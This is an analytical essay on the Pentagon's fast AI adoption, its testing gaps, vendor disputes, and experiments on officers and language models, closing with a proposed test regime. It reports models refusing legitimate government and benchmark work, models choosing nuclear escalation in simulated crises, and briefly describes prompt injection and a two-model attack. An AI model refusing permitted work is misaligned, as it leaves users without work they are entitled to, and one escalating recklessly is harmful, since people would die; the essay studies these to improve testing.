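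Some of these barriers deserved to go, and even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, call their removal long overdue. Software needs a security authorization before it can run on a military network, which can take 12 to 18 months to get. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported a wait of less than six months. A frontier model may be out of date by the time it is authorized. But the authorization covers only the danger that software poses to the network, so a model can pass while giving wrong answers. The board could speed up the security check and leave accuracy tests unchanged, but the strategy doesn't require this.

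Federal law requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions, with typical users (Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). The board cannot waive this requirement. It is less clear whether the law protects against a bad update to a language model inside a program that staff already use.

The strategy also ties funding to adoption. The AI office must measure how fast each priority project deploys its tools, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. The Pentagon will then rely mainly on the usage and mission figures to decide which AI efforts to fund and which to retire. Effect on missions is the right thing to measure but also the hardest, and a command can raise its usage figures by shutting down the old tool.

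Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a review of their funding. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, interprets this as a penalty for units that adopt AI too slowly. The rule could also discourage units from practicing how to operate without AI, because an exercise with Maven switched off might look like one that had failed to incorporate it. A sensible reviewer would see the difference, but a commander who needs the funding may not want to risk the review.

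Hegseth justified the rule by arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He is probably right about a tool that drafts emails, because mistakes do little harm and delay wastes many people's time. Whether he is right about a tool that summarizes strike files depends on how often the model is wrong, how often staff catch its errors and what they would have done without it. The strategy gives no figures for any of these, and Hegseth applied the same judgment to every use.

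Other parts of the strategy would make early adoption safer. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days, and he requires program managers to buy systems whose parts another company can replace. Replaceable parts make it easier to drop a bad model, but someone must first notice that the model is bad.

### A new model every 11 days

On May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every three months, there would be 32 new models a year, or about one every 11 days. Testers who took the full 30 days over each model would have two or three under test at any time.

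Thirty days may be enough to test one model for one job if the test data and trained people are ready on the first day, but it is much less likely to be enough for every job the model might do. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These percentages will soon be out of date as models improve. The wide spread is a better reason for caution, since it suggests that good results on one kind of question are a poor guide to results on another.

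The Pentagon could keep testing manageable by skipping most releases for its riskiest uses. A targeting staff might change models twice a year, after a proper test each time, while office workers get every update. The wording of the 30-day rule allows this, but the pressure to report fast deployment discourages it.

### Fewer people to run the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests in which ordinary troops use weapons and other major systems. In May 2025 Hegseth gave the office seven days to cut its staff. Kane and Chaudhry say it lost roughly half its staff, while Steckler says it lost nearly 74% of its staff and 80% of its budget. The higher staff figure may include contractors. The office has since removed almost 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

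The AI office has a Responsible AI unit that could do some of this work. It began setting up clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, but lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale the department needs. In the meantime, the department relies heavily on benchmarks that vendors supply.

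Congress had tried to fill the gap through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which provided for a protected environment for testing AI, a team from several offices to evaluate it, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing it. By August 18, the Pentagon had established none of the three, though all their deadlines had passed.

The Army had already seen how an internal check can help a fast program. In September 2025 its chief technology officer's staff reviewed a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield data system built by a team that includes Anduril and Palantir. An internal memo rated the prototype a very high security risk and warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

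When the memo became public that October, the Army's chief information officer replied that the review had helped the service find and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's reply is reasonable because engineers build prototypes partly to find such faults. But the Army could fix them only because someone outside the development team had looked for them and had the standing to object. The review dealt with security, so it did not show whether the system gave commanders good information.

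### The June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It directs the intelligence agencies as well as the military to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires deployment within a month, but the public text contains no such deadline. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may be more specific.

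The same memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in a variety of circumstances, including ones the system was not meant for, which is a demanding standard for a language model in a war.

Readers disagree about which half of the memorandum matters more. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn toward restraint after a year and a half of deregulation. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than change. Kane and Chaudhry think the memorandum puts speed first again.

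The memorandum's assignments support parts of each view. Trump gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and he called for an AI test range if Congress pays for it. These are real steps toward caution. But he did not name an office to test each new model before people rely on it, and the 30-day rule was already almost five months old when he asked for the testing methods.

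An executive order from June 2 lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before releasing them. If military testers took part, they could begin work before the 30 days started. However, Klare describes the review as a way to find and repair flaws, and a model can pass such a review without anyone testing it on a target file.

### Agent Network and the missed demonstrations

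Hegseth's strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects" to show how fast the Pentagon could move. The one closest to targeting is Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The Pentagon launched it in late June (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Two days later, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool of this kind and reported persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

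Agents would give staff more to check, because each option may rest on several searches and calculations. If an option arrives in seconds but a proper check takes an hour, the commander will feel pressure to skip the check.

All seven projects were due to hold a first demonstration with real users within six months, by July 9. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The June launch of Agent Network does not contradict their report, since officials can announce a project before its users have shown that it works. The delay might mean that developers found problems and took the time to fix them, but outsiders cannot tell. Officials also have little reason to announce that a project needs longer when their strategy measures success by speed.

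The Pentagon reorganized further in the fall. In November it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but said that the mission and existing programs would continue (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). In early October Hegseth had proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new command is a more serious commitment than a new model because people build careers, budgets and chains of authority around it.

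### What the Anthropic dispute shows about vendors

The contract dispute that led the Pentagon to replace Claude began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting the model on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic dropped most but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

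The company had a different reason for each ban. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, which is a question for legislators and courts as much as for engineers. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, a claim that could be tested.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give in within three days, and said he might also use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

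Anthropic could not have enforced its limits by technical means. The California court found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could not directly see how the military used the model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On August 27 the court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

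On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different, broader law. The court found that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent some national security uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reuters reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility that a model could shut down during an operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

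The two courts' findings about control are easier to reconcile than their verdicts. Anthropic cannot switch off a model the military is already running. But it trains the next version, and the military cannot keep an old one forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on this point, writing that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

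A model can also refuse legitimate work when no one intended it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Similar refusals could be more serious for a military targeting staff than for an office because they could delay urgent work.

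The 30-day rule increases this kind of dependence. A force that takes every release, instead of testing one model and keeping it for a year, is exposed to a vendor's training choices more often and has less time to notice what has changed. Trump's June memorandum addresses the problem through contracts. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives the government a legal right to refuse a bad update, but officials cannot use that right well unless someone has tested the update.

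Hegseth's strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in new AI contracts. A good argument for this is that elected officials and the commanders under them, rather than private companies, answer for how the country fights. Kane and Chaudhry accept that leaving such decisions to companies is a problem, but they object that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose the vendors that impose the fewest limits, at a time when it cannot check what any of them deliver.

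A vendor's refusal can be informative, because the vendor has usually seen more of its model's failures than anyone else. A vendor that expects to be punished for raising doubts may stay silent. The Pentagon could keep the final decision and still require every vendor to disclose where its model fails.

### The case for speed: rivals are not waiting

One argument for fielding AI quickly is that opponents adapt quickly. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) gives the example of the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and explodes. Observers documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes through mid-2024. Each drone cost $30,000 to $35,000, and many of the vehicles and radars it hit cost millions. The Lancet's maker responds to operators' complaints within weeks, while Western defense programs typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. By the time an army has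 spent those years perfecting a system, its opponent may have already learned to defeat it.

This is strong evidence for improving cheap weapons quickly, but weaker evidence for changing the language model in a headquarters every month. Lancet crews have one job and can often see on video whether they hit the target, whereas officers who read a model's summary may never learn that it left something out. The 77.7% hit rate is also Russia's own claim, and Ruzic notes that secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying how often the drone fails.

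A rival's early adoption of a technology is also poor evidence that adopting early works. Sullivan explains that armed forces plan for the worst and adopt early because they are uncertain about the enemy. If each side takes the other's purchases as proof that a system works, both can end up depending on systems that neither has tested.

Other armed forces' practice gives mixed support for the American approach. A British defense minister has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two, and Britain increased its drone deliveries to Ukraine from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. According to *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025), NATO members already use AI with different confidence thresholds and rules, so two allies can act differently on the same information. Frequent changes of model could add to the confusion. China moves commercial AI into military use through established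 channels, according to Ruzic, who infers much of how this works from outside indicators. A Chinese military newspaper has published a theory of war that treats slow Western decisions as an opening to exploit, which supports fielding models quickly. But Steckler reports that Chinese soldiers are also training to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. This would be easier against an American force that fielded untested models.

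### What only use can teach

Long testing can also fail to produce a system that the military wants to keep. The Navy's unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to give it up. Ukraine, by contrast, has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its developers update software while units are fighting, and they learn things from real jamming, weather and deception that they would not learn on a test range.

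The argument is convincing when users can see a failure and have an alternative. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That works with cheap drones, but it would not have helped with the Minab target file, because nobody involved seems to have known the file was wrong until after children had died.

An organization learns from using AI only if it keeps records. Kreps proposes that every AI recommendation include the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision. Without the model version, a force that updates its models every month could not tell which one had made a mistake.

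Some faults also do less harm if they are found before a system is fielded. American Switchblade drones reached the field quickly but performed poorly in Ukraine because early tests had not prepared them for heavy jamming. The XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises with Maven were a better compromise, since they combined frequent updates with independent testing.

### People make mistakes too

Delaying a new model can also harm people, because the existing process already kills people by mistake. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012. In these cases, analysts saw what they expected to see. If a new model could catch even some of these errors, every month of testing would leave people exposed to mistakes that the military could have prevented. Supporters of speed can fairly ask why critics hold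 the software to a standard of proof that they never applied to the staff.

A force should compare how trained people perform on the same targets without a model, with the old model and with the new one. If they make fewer mistakes with the new model, that is a reason to field it at once. Without this comparison, the record of human error shows that there is room for improvement, but not that the new model provides it.

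Faster targeting can also increase the number of mistakes even when accuracy improves. Suppose people wrongly identify 10 of every 1,000 targets, and software cuts this to 5. If the software also lets the force strike three times as many targets, the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 15. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives overall, but the lower error rate alone does not show that civilians are safer. Sullivan makes a similar point about the law, which requires forces to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage one strike at a time. A force could obey it in every strike and still kill many more civilians because it had found many more targets.

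### No time to reorganize once the war has started

The hardest argument to answer is Steckler's warning that once a major war begins, it may be too late to make the changes that AI requires. Using autonomous drones fully would require new doctrine, units, training and supply chains, and factories that do not depend on Chinese parts. The history of radar supports this view. If the RAF had waited for war before training its controllers and laying its telephone lines, even a perfect radar set would not have saved it in 1940.

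But a force can do most of these slow tasks without committing to a particular model. It can clean up its databases, train staff to question AI output, build secure computing centers and hire testers now. All of this will still be useful when the current models are obsolete. The model is one of the quicker parts to change, as the replacement of Claude showed.

A wrong reform is also more dangerous when time is short. The Eighth Army had to relearn its older methods mid-campaign, and the US Army took years to undo its pentomic divisions even in peacetime. If a large war may leave no time to adopt AI, it may also leave no time to rebuild the skills and units that a force gave up for AI.

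Steckler wants the military to move faster, but he recommends modernizing its tests instead of gutting them. He points to the M-16 rifle, which the United States rushed to Vietnam and which often failed the marines who relied on it. In his smaller example, from the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an available AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

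## Experiments with officers, cadets and language models

Hegseth's strategy gave no figures for how often staff catch a model's mistakes or how well they work without a model. Researchers have begun to measure both, mostly with simple tasks and invented scenarios. Some results favor the officers and others favor the software, but none of the experiments closely reproduces the conditions of a wartime headquarters.

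### Cadets, the public and bad advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, five easy and five hard, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The pictures hid part of the aircraft, and some of the hard ones hid one of the three features completely.

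Participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and they received no advice and could not change their answer.

In the paper's summary tables, cadets switched their answer 14% of the time and the public 23%. The text gives lower rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both sets of figures cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

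About half the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake, and the rounds with wrong advice are more informative. When the AI was wrong in the easy rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The paper's unadjusted rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

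Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at similar rates, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, but their counts make this doubtful. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed, and they count 516. The public's numbers show the same problem. The 44.4% figure therefore probably includes many people who kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with. If so, the rates for accepting wrong advice are also too low, because they include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to its answer.

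Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was labelled human or AI made little difference to them, and the public barely reacted to either label. The cadets' response to testing was sensible, but in this experiment the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. A good test record will make officers more willing to accept a system's wrong answers as well as its right ones, which is dangerous if the tests were poor.

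The researchers suggest that military education and AI training explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. AI tools became much more common in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates allow for this difference in skill, although five practice rounds measure it only crudely.

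The task was also much simpler than building a target file. Cadets could see the aircraft and check it against a guide, whereas an officer reading a model's summary may never see the original evidence. The cadets had a short time limit but no combat pressure, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid-career and senior officers, who are closer to the people who approve strikes.

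### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on tasks closer to the work of a real staff. In trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), AI tools and military operators solve the same battle problems, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft. Breaking Defense (2025) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* report results from the first two rounds. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third.

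| Round in 2025 | Speed of the AI tools | Quality of their plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | About 7 times faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | A recommendation in under 10 seconds; options at about 400 times the human rate | About as accurate as people; one tool's plans were 70% valid |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

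In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is more than any commander can compare. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be bad, and someone would have to find them. One general said the tools' errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the general's caution with the enthusiasm of the official press release. But the faults may have been easy to fix. Developers had only two weeks, and the Air Force said that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid solutions from 70% to more than 90%.

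The DASH 3 experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team brought software tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with data on missiles and jammers. The best tool's plans were workable twice as often as the people's, and the organizers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output).

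John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, described several limits of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and networks. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so its software could use them.

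The result still has some value despite the unfamiliar problems, because staff in wartime often face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool with perfect recall of 20 pages would be useful then. The data preparation is a more serious limitation, because there may be no time for it in the first days of a war.

The 97% figure also compares the best tool with people's overall performance. Neither account reports the share for the other tools or for plans that people made with a tool's help, which is how the Air Force intends to use the software. They also don't report the number of plans or whether the evaluators knew which ones came from software. One lieutenant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

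A plan that evaluators consider workable might still fail against an enemy. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, so organizers added its effects by hand. The trial also provides little evidence of whether developers had fixed the kind of sensor error seen in DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations and that proposing options is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

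The Air Force ran a larger trial in May 2026. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again showed much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in the latest DASH round, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, and researchers measured the operators' workload. Speed and workload matter, but they do not show whether the plans were good.

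### What models leave out

The most recent test of models on military planning produced less favorable results. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the first step in planning an operation, in which a staff reads all its information and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The study, published in October 2026, included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so its results are fairly current.

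Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents. The documents included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. AI models wrote briefs on the crises, and another AI model graded them against 1,257 criteria, also written by the experts, covering what a good brief should do and what mistakes it should avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the criteria.

Models met 58% of requirements when the answer was in one document, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer something that was not in any document. They were weakest at working out what information the commander would need next. In one scenario the documents listed seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners", which was true but too vague for a staff to plan from.

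Of the requirements that models failed to meet, about 60% were simple omissions, 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported content, and the classification method could not sort another 28%. These results look very different from the high rates of false answers on HalluLens, but that benchmark depends heavily on a model's recall, whereas here the model was given the documents.

However, the 1.6% is a share of failures, not of everything the models wrote, so it is not a hallucination rate. The grader also had no access to the documents, so it could detect an invented detail only if one of the requirements covered it.

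It is more worrying that each brief contained about four of the mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. When models set out the known facts, they made 44% of the listed mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for coverage, so the best choice of model depends on whether mistakes or omissions would do more harm.

Nobody wrote human briefs for comparison, because each would have taken a planning team a week or more. The 62% therefore shows that models miss a great deal, but we can't tell from it whether they miss more than a human staff would. Four trained planners who graded the same 190 items split two against two on 26 of them. Scale AI, which led the study, has a commercial interest in the subject because it markets a chatbot for classified government data.

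### Legal limits and refusals

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models propose lawful attacks. In January and February 2026, the researchers gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Many involved dilemmas such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions that raised a legal constraint, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31% to 38.5%.

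The small models' results matter because a unit cut off from its network might have only small models to use. Most violations happened because a model did not recognize that a legal limit applied. Tactical decisions were also worse in cities and in lopsided fights. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country and 0.80 in towns.

The top scores are less certain than they look because three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as the judges. They used detailed checklists written by experts, but a judge may still miss errors that it would also make. The large gap between the leading models and the small ones is more reliable than the difference between 92% and 88.5%.

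GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18% of the scenarios. All three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, without explanation, in every brief it wrote for one crisis and four of five for another. A staff that relied on one model might not discover such a gap until the war it affected had begun.

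### Simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have asked models to play or advise national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Those models are now obsolete. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Their design remains useful because it included people.

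*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides privately assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides made nuclear threats or signals, as distinct from using the weapons, in 95% of games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

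Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Still, a targeting staff under time pressure would want to know whether its model gives different advice when the prompt mentions a deadline.

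*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., August 2026) found much more restraint. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose one of five options in a crisis. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but each used them in less than 2%.

Much of the difference probably comes from the format. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of games. The rest may come from the pressure of a contest that one side had to win. Researchers can therefore learn little from a single question about how a model would behave over a long crisis, or from a dramatic game about how it would advise a staff officer who asks once.

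Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistent answers are not necessarily good advice, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

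Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and newer models may behave differently. The 2026 benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more reckless than officials would be.

### Why a better model still needs checking

Many of these problems will probably shrink as models improve, but people may become less likely to catch the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who check a system many times and find nothing wrong eventually stop checking.

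Suppose a tool makes 10 mistakes in every 100 recommendations and wary staff catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. A more accurate tool makes only 4 mistakes, but staff trust it and catch just 1, so 3 get through. The second tool is safer than the first only if staff catch at least 3 of its 4 mistakes. But a tool that made only 1 mistake in 100 would be safer than the first even if nobody checked it.

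That is true only while conditions stay the same. A new region or a deceptive enemy could raise the error rate after staff have lost the habit of checking for errors. Probasco and colleagues also warn that users may use a conversational model for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

The West Point experiment cannot show how strong this effect would be among officers, because its AI was wrong about half the time and cadets had little reason to trust it. Users would have much more reason to trust the best tool in DASH 3, since 97% of its plans were rated workable. Patriot crews had likewise learned to trust a system that was usually right.

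## How to test AI decision support before and after it is fielded

A commander deciding whether to rely on an AI tool needs to know how often their staff will make mistakes when using it with its own data and at wartime pace. The experiments with officers and models do not measure this, because they used simplified tasks and invented or stand-in data.

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, it committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026). Their August study, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examines how much confidence today's test methods can justify in AI agents used in a headquarters.

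Testing starts from the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable, which consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For example, the claim might be that a tool recognizes schools on a target list, and the evidence might be its results on 300 known schools in Iraq. The reasoning would then have to include why those results should hold in another country. Testers gather the evidence and evaluators judge it, but someone outside the test organization usually decides whether to field the tool, and that person also weighs need, cost and schedule. They may have good reason to field a tool with weak results in an emergency, and the assurance case should make clear how weak the results are.

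### Seven steps, from the desk to the field

The steps below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, starting with the least, so that a bad system fails before it takes up a whole staff's time. The RAF's controllers at Biggin Hill also worked up from easy interceptions to hard ones.

1. Define the task and the limits of use. Testers write down who will use the system, for which decisions, with which data, and where nobody may use it. Developers of self-driving cars do this by listing the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the method, but warn that conditions in war are harder to list because an enemy keeps changing them.
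2. Compare the system with a human baseline, which is how well trained people do the same task without it. Both work on the same operational cases, and the testers know the right answers from some independent source. They count missed targets and false identifications separately. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centers to do this on classified data.
3. Test it under deception, jamming and missing data. Testers cut off a data feed, age a database entry by ten years or plant false reports. They also try prompt injection, in which an enemy hides text in a document and the model obeys it as an instruction. Checking that a file has the right format will not catch this.
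4. Test the staff and the system together at wartime tempo. One staff works without the tool, one with the current version and one with the new version. Testers secretly plant wrong recommendations and count how many each staff catches.
5. Run the system beside the old method without acting on its output. The officers doing the real work must not see that output, or it will influence the method it is supposed to be compared with. Testers then investigate every disagreement. They also check a sample of agreements, because both methods may have relied on the same outdated record.
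6. Field it in stages, with a named person who has the authority to stop it. A single unit starts with low-risk work. The force writes down in advance which results would halt the rollout, and the unit keeps practicing its fallback.
7. Test again after every change of model, and after a new data source, tool or region. An agent that gains access to another database is a different system, even if the model inside it is the same.

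Testers also need to attack the whole system, because combining safe components can produce an unsafe system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, so we can infer little about Maven from the percentages, but a headquarters that connects several vendors' models is exposed to the same kind of attack.

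### How many cases a test needs

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. Completing 300 trials without an error therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit. Supporting a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

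A single mistake in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. With one mistake allowed, testers need roughly 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the number of decisions. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran. If 1% of those had been mistaken, that would have been about 130 targets, compared with 13 at 0.1%.

Comparing software with people usually takes more cases. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and analysts are right 84% of the time. The number of cases needed in each group is about

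7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,440.

The factor 7.85 follows from the conventional choice to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With 200 cases per group, the chance of detecting the four-point gap is only about 18%. If a vendor ran a test that small and found "no significant difference", the result would be weak evidence that the gap doesn't exist.

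A test needs far fewer cases to detect a large gap between software and analysts than a small one. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' 2024 evaluations, Maven scored 60% and analysts 84%. About 50 cases per group would have been enough to detect that difference. If the software now scores nearly as well as analysts, the corps would need a far bigger test.

Testing the software and the analysts on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. If one is right and the other wrong on only 12% of cases, about 590 shared cases can reveal a four-percentage-point gap in accuracy.

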